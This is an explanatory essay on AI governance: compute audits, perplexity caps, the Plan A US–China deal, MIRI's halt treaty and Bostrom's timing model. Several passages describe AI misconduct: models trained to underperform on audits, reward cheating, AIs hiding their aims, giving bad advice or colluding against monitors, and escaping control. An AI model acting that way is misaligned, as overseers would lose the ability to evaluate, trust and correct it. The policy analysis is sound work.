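In August the AI Futures Project described a well-run risk limit as its best guess at the ideal system. By the end of November, it was publishing objections to pacing based on safety cases, which are a company's arguments that its model will not cause harm or escape control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on debatable judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and might end up endorsing dangerous work. A system that only blocks the release of dangerous models would also not stop thieves from stealing research methods before any such model exists. Westover's objections are strong while safety science is immature, and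 they support a crude limit on compute for now, even though it would slow some work that should not be slowed.

### How auditors would follow the compute

To enforce almost any of these rules, an auditor has to know what all of a company's chips are doing. That includes the age limit, because a company could break it by running its newest model on unmonitored chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies begin by regularly reporting how they use their compute, with outside auditors checking the reports.

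In the fuller online version of the November proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how this could work. The company records every job its chips run, including the hours used, the type of chip, the person or customer responsible, the model and the data. Someone then converts the different chips to a common unit, sorts the jobs into capabilities research and other uses, and publishes the totals. Dean and Larsen think this basic method would fail once companies had a strong reason to cheat, but they believe auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra checks. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, the error is small compared with the 64% that capabilities research takes in their example, but larger than the 5% that the August rule would permit. Their own proposal uses a looser cap of 15%.

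Auditors would also have to test companies' unreleased models, so that the government could tighten the shares if progress remained too fast. A company might train a model to do badly on those tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by training the model a little more on the tested tasks, which would bring out hidden abilities, and by using AI to search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to do badly.

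Anthropic has begun some of this voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things to report, including how the company allocates compute, and released a first set of figures. Anthropic also gave METR a high level of access in October to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind them. A regulator would need a legal right to see the full evidence.

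### Limiting prediction ability instead of compute

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on what a model can do. Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of a text, a stage known as pretraining. Perplexity measures how well it predicts. If a model gives the correct fragments of a test text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its log-perplexity, or loss, is

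loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A lower loss means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. By the formula above, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct fragment, and 0.76 to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7.

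In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. They would agree not to go below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a defined milestone. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, to be loosened as safety methods improve. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they argue that people could be unable to control even an AI with the right aims if it were far beyond their understanding.

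A limit on perplexity would have one clear advantage over a limit on FLOP, because it would account for better pretraining methods. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

The disadvantage is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, such as correct solutions to problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Anthropic's research") reproduces some of the figures,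 which compare the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's index of general ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scored below both o1 and o3. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on loss set slightly below GPT-4's would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

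Kaplan also objects that developers can change their loss by altering how they train a model or set up the test, and that they would put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit covered only pretraining. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning may be more dangerous, and one reason to agree is that rewarding a model for high scores can teach it to get them by cheating. Kaplan would rather track general ability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

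*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how to cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z gives some correct fragments of text a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. The paper also warns of an overhang of methods, in which companies would keep discovering better ways to pretrain models without using them. A thief could benefit from these discoveries at once, and AI could advance very suddenly when the limit ended.

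Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because it would slow progress and set a precedent for later rules, though they think other pacing rules would work better. A perplexity limit misses gains from reinforcement learning. A cap on capabilities compute would cover them, because reinforcement learning also needs chips, but it would not limit gains from better algorithms, so a government would do better to use both.

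### Whether rivals would overtake

The usual objection is that Chinese developers would keep going and take the lead. By the estimate discussed earlier, China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. A cap would only slow those companies. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the start of explosive AI self-improvement by a year. If both estimates are right, the United States could gain that year and still be ahead when it ended. But the margin is small, and keeping it would require better American security.

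The AI Futures Project adds that China might introduce similar rules voluntarily, because its government also has reason to fear losing control of AI. If China did not, American companies could speed up again, because they would still have all their chips and could move them back to capabilities research. A cap is therefore less risky than building fewer data centres, but the slowdown would also be easy to abandon, and a government that overestimated Chinese progress could end it unnecessarily. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up a more durable international system.

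## International agreements that let development continue under limits

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends a detailed plan, called Plan A, under which the United States and China would take joint control of nearly all AI chips, keep developing AI, and together raise the limit on its abilities in agreed steps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prefer a treaty that halts frontier training.

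The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Its writers assume that American leaders choose wisely, but that China and other countries act in their own interest and cheat when they would gain from it.

### The sequence of steps

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the deal starts by controlling sales of new chips. Nearly all the firms that design or make AI chips are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. The US and Chinese governments order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to check. They also trace the chips already in use, and the AI Futures Project expects them to find about 98.5% of these.

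Owners then move their chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other country's auditors can enter. Each side can see what the other's chips are doing through monitoring equipment that engineers could finish in a year or two. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still train and sell models.

In the early 2030s the two governments begin raising a shared ceiling on AI ability, at the same time and by the same amount. Anyone in the world can use the resulting models. Other countries accept the rules in return for access, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, but they have little formal power.

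In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops at roughly the level of the best human experts. The world still changes very quickly. In the scenario, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37. The governments limit growth too, because a difference in growth rates could upset the balance between them. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, then after ten years the American economy would have gained on the Chinese one by a factor of

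(2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3.

Under the AI 2040 plan, governments auction permits for new computing and robot capacity and use the money to pay every citizen a dividend (Buteau, *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*).

During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AIs work on making more capable systems safe. By about 2040, people trust the AIs enough to put them in charge of the most dangerous levers of power, such as nuclear weapons, while human governments still set policy. Superintelligence follows soon after, but Astral Codex Ten says this timing is mostly for the sake of the story. Once trustworthy AI could prevent wars and cheating, waiting until 2100 would carry much less risk.

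### Why the plan restricts algorithms more than chips

Plan A lets the world's stock of chips grow quickly and puts its tightest limits on better algorithms. One reason, given in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is that algorithms spread to covert projects and compute doesn't. Suppose a covert project has 1% of the world's AI compute when the deal begins and can't add any. If the legal stock grows tenfold, the project's share falls to about 0.1%. But a better algorithm would make the project's chips more useful as well as the legal ones.

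The drawback is a compute overhang, a buildup of compute that some critics call "dry tinder". Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal broke down after some years, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before, and everything would happen faster.

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with mutually assured destruction in nuclear strategy. Each country can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's chips, as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes, or the newest computers might be located on territory the rival can reach, as *What Plan A Cannot Verify* describes. A country that broke the deal to use its new chips in a race would lose them, and both countries would return to roughly the compute they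 had at the start.

This removes much of the reward for breaking the deal, but it can't fully return the world to its earlier state. Researchers would remember any methods they had found in the meantime and could run them on the surviving chips. By then each country would also depend on AI for much of its economy, so carrying out the threat would be extremely costly.

Restricting the supply of chips is one way to avoid the overhang, and it would also slow the search for better algorithms. A contributor who discussed this variant with the AI Futures Project thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years by itself in many scenarios. One of Plan A's authors ranks it among about five plans that compete with the published version. The variant would be easier to enforce, but it would give up much of the growth that makes Plan A attractive to governments and voters.

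### Publishing the research

Under "total research transparency", AI companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, including failed experiments and safety problems. They keep the finished weights secret so that nobody can steal a model and run it on hidden chips.

Openness is meant to stop companies from concealing dangerous experiments, and to stop both companies and governments from secretly training models to be loyal to them. It would also give companies less reason to race. At present, a developer might gain an advantage from a design whose reasoning people can't read, even though this makes the model harder to monitor. If competitors could copy the design at once, the developer would take the safety risk without gaining the advantage.

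Transparency also addresses the risk that oversight will leak developers' secrets to rival countries, which Carlsmith considers a serious barrier to international deals. A company can show its secrets to a domestic regulator that doesn't compete with it, but rival countries may have no such neutral body. If American developers needed an international agency to approve their next model, and some of the agency's staff were Chinese or secretly working for China, the US government would expect the methods to leak. Plan A avoids this problem by giving the methods away, so the leading country also gives up its lead in algorithms. Carlsmith expects national security officials to find that very hard to accept.

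Publishing methods also helps covert projects. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, compared with 14% if researchers lived and worked inside sealed sites. It accepts the leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects, and thinks regulators make fewer mistakes when outside scientists can check the evidence.

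A critic in the same online discussion would prefer to let only researchers with security clearance see advanced work, because someone might publish a method that produces superintelligence on modest hardware. Another participant pointed out that both governments would still know the method, and each could use it secretly. Secrecy would delay the spread of such a discovery, but the discovery might end the deal anyway. Plan A therefore depends on regulators stopping dangerous lines of research early.

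### Why not wait longer

Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons for the two countries to move on within a decade or two rather than wait as long as possible, even if slower is safer.

An international deal to limit AI development may collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran after little more than two years. The AI Futures Project estimates around a 50% chance that its own deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040.

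Hidden chips would also keep working. The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with the missing 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Figures that Carlsmith cites suggest less time. By one estimate from 2024, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with 1.5% of the leader's compute could match the point at which the leader stopped after

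8 months × log₂(1 ÷ 0.015) ≈ 48 months.

The two figures measure different things, because matching a paused leader is different from gaining a decisive advantage over it. Progress should also slow when legal research is restricted and the covert team has few chips for experiments. But the gap between four years and more than ten shows how much Plan A relies on its limits on algorithms.

The last reason is that the technology keeps getting cheaper. A system that needs an enormous data centre today might eventually run on a university department's equipment. Inspectors could not find every computer of that size without very intrusive surveillance, so neither side could be sure the other was complying.

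These are reasons to focus on using the time well rather than on setting a fixed end date. If safety research fails, the plan allows the pause at expert level to continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, roughly twice Greenblatt's earlier estimate of the risk of AI takeover under a plan of this kind.

### Why rivals might agree

Whether two rivals can agree to slow down depends on how they value the possible outcomes. Carlsmith's example, described earlier, gave extinction risks of 50% if your country wins the race, 60% if the rival does and 10% if neither rushes. To turn this into a game, suppose that survival is worth 1 in a world led by your country, 0.2 in a world led by the rival and 0.6 in a world where power is shared. Extinction is worth 0. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The expected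 values for your country are then as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.29 |

A government does better by matching its rival. If the rival rushes, rushing yields 0.29 and holding back 0.08, while if the rival holds back, holding back yields 0.54 and rushing 0.50. This is a stag hunt, in which expectations can be self-fulfilling, so a government that announces that its rival is certain to race gives the rival a reason to race.

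A small change in values produces a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared world is worth only 0.5, mutual restraint yields 0.45, and each country does better by rushing whatever its rival does. Both still prefer mutual restraint to a race, which yields 0.29. The dilemma arises when the shared world is worth less than 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56.

Monitoring can make a deal hold even then. If your rival would quickly notice you rushing and rush too, cheating would bring you about 0.29 instead of 0.50, and you would do better to comply. The threat to destroy new data centres makes cheating even less attractive.

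Some leaders fit neither game. To a leader who thinks the risk of extinction is zero, a race at even odds is worth 0.6. The shared world is worth the same, so the leader gains nothing by signing. Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful case, in which a second reckless project adds so much danger that a country should hold back even if its rival rushes.

The country that is behind has more to gain from a deal. If one country has an 80% chance of winning the race, then by the original values, racing is worth about 0.42 to that country and 0.16 to its rival, while a deal is worth 0.54 to each. The rival therefore gains about three times as much from signing. The AI Futures Project expects China to agree mainly for this reason, since an enforced tie is better than losing.

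The argument that China would sign a deal is weaker if China doesn't think it is losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that China leads in batteries, electricity production, industrial robots and many other technologies, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI would be fatal. One of the plan's authors conceded that this would significantly undermine the case that China would sign, but added that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. A deal therefore requires that both sides fear the technology and that at least one fears losing.

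American leaders might also have domestic reasons to sign. Kokotajlo argues that someone who controlled superintelligence might be able to become a dictator at home, which a president can't do with nuclear weapons. He compares the cooperation he has in mind to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials were in constant contact about a common enemy while the Soviet Union spied on the American atomic bomb project.

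### A gradual route through allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) takes a more gradual approach, with access to chips as the reward for joining. It proposes four institutions that could grow out of existing policies over years or decades.

The first consists of domestic rules that apply above a compute threshold, initially 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers notify the government before a large training run, and later have to submit a risk assessment and perhaps obtain approval. They also protect their models from theft, report how large data centres are used, and let outsiders test models before release.

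An International AI Agency would then align these national rules. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would set standards, check compliance and help members share the benefits of the technology. Belfield expects inspections to come last. The IAEA adopted its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after it was founded.

A Secure Chips Agreement puts pressure on countries to join. Members refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country the agency has not certified, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material. Members begin with a register of chips, which would need reports from as few as six companies. Belfield thinks the threat would be effective because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't simply stockpile them. The supply chain is also unusually narrow, with between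 one and three manufacturers worldwide for many steps in making AI chips, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the controlled nuclear goods.

Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would build frontier models together. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs while America leads. The project might one day carry out training runs of 10²⁹ FLOP, about 800 times as much compute as the 90-day run on 20,000 H100s calculated earlier. Belfield argues that a joint project would be less likely than a single government to misuse AI or frighten its rivals, though harder to set up.

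| | Plan A | Belfield's institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members | The United States and China | The United States and its allies |
| Reason to comply | Fear of a race and of losing new data centres | Access to advanced chips |
| Who builds frontier AI | Many companies in several countries | Eventually one allied project |
| Treatment of research | Nearly all public | Secret, with strict security |

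Belfield's plan is easier to start because it doesn't require an early bargain with China. Belfield expects the agency to begin without China and considers a joint American–Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. But if China stayed outside the system, it could keep developing AI with its own chips, so the allies could slow down only as far as their lead allowed. The Secure Chips Agreement would let China regain access to chips by accepting inspections, and the allied project could later become the place where rivals check one another. Both steps would need much the same trust and verification as Plan A.

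### Deciding when to raise the ceiling

Plan A has detailed rules for finding chips but almost none for settling disagreements about how to use them. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a joint ban. In general, practices become illegal when a majority of countries, weighted by bargaining power, consider them unsafe.

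The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* thinks governments would hesitate to put much of their economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two sides would settle disputes. Nuclear deterrence is more stable partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a dangerous advance in AI may be visible only to experts who disagree about it. A country might also destroy its rival's compute for unrelated reasons, for instance if its own economy depended less on AI.

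One of the plan's authors replied that the AI Futures Project would welcome a better procedure, and that transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even without one. That may be true once a deal exists, but the critic argues that countries might not sign one without such a procedure.

It would help to keep the ceiling where it is by default unless both countries agreed to raise it, so that an ordinary disagreement would lead to delay rather than threats. But either side could then block progress to win concessions on something else, and the rule would not settle whether a new technique had already broken the ceiling. As *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out, people still have to decide whether an anomaly in the records is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project.

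The critic also worries about surveillance, because governments could gain access to nearly everything people do with AI. The plan guarantees that companies won't store users' data, but this guarantee covers the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s worldwide. The plan allows up to 100 billion H100-equivalents without it, a million times as much. The author answered that the plan would still work if the guarantee covered a much larger share of compute, and that surveillance would probably be worse under the alternatives, where fewer companies and countries have frontier AI.

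### Controlling expert-level AI

The mid-2030s pause is safe only if people can control very large numbers of AIs as capable as the best human experts. Plan A doesn't assume that these systems share human aims. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres whose connections are so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and whose guards search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch each model's actions and report anything suspicious to people. Testers try to break the defences, and researchers build deliberately misaligned models to see what they would do.

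Some critics doubt that any such arrangement could hold, because they expect millions of brilliant AIs to escape political control or to invent superintelligence long before 2040. The AI Futures Project replies that AI research on legal chips would be public and tightly regulated, while illegal research would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that leading labs had before the deal. It estimates a 10% chance that a covert project would reach the level of the best experts before 2040.

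This is a reasonable answer to the fear of secret research, but it does less to address AIs' influence over people. In the scenario, AIs do most of the work in the economy and advise voters and politicians. A misaligned system might be able to achieve its aims by giving bad advice, without leaving its data centre. Having rival AIs check the advice would help unless they shared the same flaw or cooperated with one another. Kokotajlo himself warns that a capable AI could hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so years without an incident would be limited evidence of safety.

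### Finding the political will

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, governments will probably become more willing to act as AI changes the world, but covert projects are much more dangerous if the deal starts after AI has taken over much of AI research. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI fully automates coding, though an earlier start would be safer.

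A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that politicians would connect AI with China in the way the plan requires. Voters who dislike AI companies might prefer that the government take them over, and a government that believed in superintelligence might not leave it in private hands. Relations between the US and China are also poor. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, observe that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI.

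Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, which would slow Chinese developers too, and then invite China to do the same. Meanwhile, American auditors would gain experience with the kind of monitoring a later agreement would need.

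## A long international halt to frontier AI training

Plan A would let developers keep improving AI until it matched the best human experts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that has long warned about superintelligence, wants governments to stop much earlier and be ready to wait for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for such a halt, led by the United States and China. MIRI was still promoting the proposal in May 2026, when its *Summary* (2026) argued again that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

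### The case for stopping early

An AI's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read them well enough to say what the system is aiming for, let alone to give it a particular aim. Companies have also failed to solve easier problems, such as stopping models from cheating on tasks or from answering dangerous requests. With superintelligence, people might not get a second attempt. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction reason enough to stop, because regulators in other industries demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

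A government that waits to halt training until the danger is closer could easily wait too long, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control everyone who runs it.

That problem has grown since MIRI published the draft. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer. By late 2026, AI was already speeding up AI research. A treaty signed now would have to restrict not only the training of new models but also what some existing models do, and that would require more intrusive inspections.

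MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree most about who should do the safety research. Under Plan A, huge numbers of expert-level AIs would do it. Scher and colleagues think AIs weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem, and those strong enough to solve it may be untrustworthy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would rather use the halt to make some humans more intelligent and have them do the research. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains, since scientists would have to develop the methods and produce enhanced people, who would then have to solve the problem at human speed.

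### How the limits fit together

The draft sets several limits on training, and one on how many chips anyone can keep together without inspection.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
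| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Free of oversight |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much compute. The 90-day run on 20,000 H100s described earlier came to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 8-bit numbers, or 120 times the limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and the treaty would let people keep using them.

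The limit on clusters makes more sense alongside the limits on training. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If 16 of them run at half that speed, they perform

16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

They would therefore need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues' estimates are half as long because they assume the faster 8-bit format. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so a developer who switched to that format would also use up the allowance faster.

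Someone with an unmonitored cluster within the 16-H100 limit could train a model that needs approval, but could hardly train a prohibited one. Scher and colleagues consider models at the lower training compute limit harmless with 2025 methods, so this gap is tolerable. With 1,000 unmonitored H100s, training would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in only 23 days. A cluster limit well below 16 would be safer still, but clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already very hard for inspectors to find. The limit of 16 also spares hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

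The limit on further training of older models is easier to evade. Sixteen H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in less than five months, and anyone can download powerful open-weight models to train further. Someone could also spread a job across several small clusters. Ten clusters of sixteen H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time if they ran with no loss of efficiency. To prevent this, the draft treats chips with fast connections between them as one cluster and restricts research on distributed training.

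### Why the treaty also restricts research

Limits on compute become less effective as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then in four years 16 H100s could finish in about 18 days a job that would take them four years today. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, roughly two years' progress at once. An entirely different approach to AI might need very little compute, and governments might get no warning of it.

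The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on more efficient AI chips and on how to manufacture them. An international technical body would decide which projects to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Researchers could still develop AI for specific uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling.

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could monitor the most important AI researchers, because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Officials from the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers might work on a new approach without anyone noticing.

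Carlsmith expects a determined government to enforce such a ban fairly well at home, where states already outlaw some weapons research. Enforcing it between rivals is much harder. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining a treaty that banned such weapons but had no effective inspections. Carlsmith also fears that any surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret AI research would be frightening in itself. If each country suspects the other of secretly improving its algorithms, both have reason to do the same, even if they have brought their chips under control.

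Compute controls help somewhat, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. But a halt of several decades would depend heavily on the research ban, which is much harder to verify than the limits on chips.

### Finding the chips already in use

Some proposals monitor only new chips, on the theory that these will soon vastly outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not on their share of the world's total. They think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half speed would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours.

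Governments would start with the largest clusters, which are easiest to find and hold most of the chips. They would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take up to two years. The treaty text is more ambitious, giving countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could make owners move their chips to another building, but the owners would keep the chips and could use them remotely.

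### Enforcement

The halt would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but no other country did, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

A government that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. The treaty's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, could then send inspectors. The host would have to admit them within 24 hours. If the problem continued, countries could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker would have to explain what it was targeting and when it would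 stop, and other members would agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression. All of this would also apply to countries outside the treaty.

The procedure has a serious weakness when the suspect is one of the two leading powers. The Executive Council acts only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and, in the end, on its willingness to attack a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues believe leaders would take such steps once they understood the danger. They spell out the threat in the treaty because they think it would deter cheating.

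### When the halt would end

The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest ending the halt once safety researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and the world has a cautious, internationally monitored project to build it. Governments might also want solutions to mass unemployment and the concentration of power first.

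The halt would continue unless the United States and China both agreed to loosen the limits. This requirement would protect the halt from commercial pressure, but it would also let either country block a safe restart. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so Scher and colleagues do not assume that countries would always obey such rules.

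### Other ways to use compute limits

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for temporarily stopping training above a compute threshold. It relies more than MIRI's proposal does on the chips themselves, which could, for example, block operations beyond a set number. The paper does not commit to specific limits, but mentions some often cited in regulatory proposals, such as 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster. A cluster that fast is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, over 6,000 times MIRI's limit. At half speed, it could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in just over two days. Regulators could use a cluster limit that high to decide whom to monitor, but it would do little to enforce the training limit.

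Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest keeping the threshold up to date by having regulators lower it whenever a new model uses less compute to match an older one on a broad set of tests. The MIRI draft gives a similar power to the head of its technical body, who could tighten a limit immediately for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to approve the change.

Two other plans differ more in their aims. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, using compute limits as part of a licensing system. *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes giving up AI systems that combine high ability, generality and autonomy, and developing "tool AI" instead. According to Carlsmith, Aguirre discusses controls including speed limits on chips and meters on how much work models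 do, which cover the use of AI as well as its training. Carlsmith doubts that tools would provide as many benefits as Aguirre hopes.

### What waiting costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people now alive could lose a great deal from a long halt. About 170,000 people die every day, and safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and ageing. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation when refusing it is also risky.

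In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. Safe superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x can be as high as 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, x could be no higher than a third.

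This model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, so it can't show how long to wait. Bostrom therefore adds a risk that falls as safety research advances. The best delay is then usually less than ten years. If research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. The longest delays make sense when the initial risk is very high and research makes slow but useful progress. Under many assumptions, the best course in Bostrom's model is to develop human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, whereas MIRI wants development to stop before anyone builds human-level AI.

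In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. A preface to the online version says that the paper leaves out the goal of minimising existential risk, and that a final judgement would have to include other factors.

Carlsmith gives much more weight to future generations than Bostrom does. By the estimate described earlier, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom overstates the risk of dying during a delay. Bostrom's assumption that people have 40 years left to live implies that 2.5% of them die each year, whereas the actual figure is about 0.75%. The lower figure is more accurate for a delay of a few years. Over several decades, people now alive would grow old, and their death rate would rise towards Bostrom's figure or beyond it.

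These differences matter a great deal for a halt as long as the one MIRI has in mind. Suppose that 30 years of research would make superintelligence completely safe, and that safe superintelligence would abolish all other risks. Waiting is then better than launching now if the present risk from AI is greater than the risk of dying from something else in the meantime. With a yearly risk r, that is

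1 − (1 − r)³⁰.

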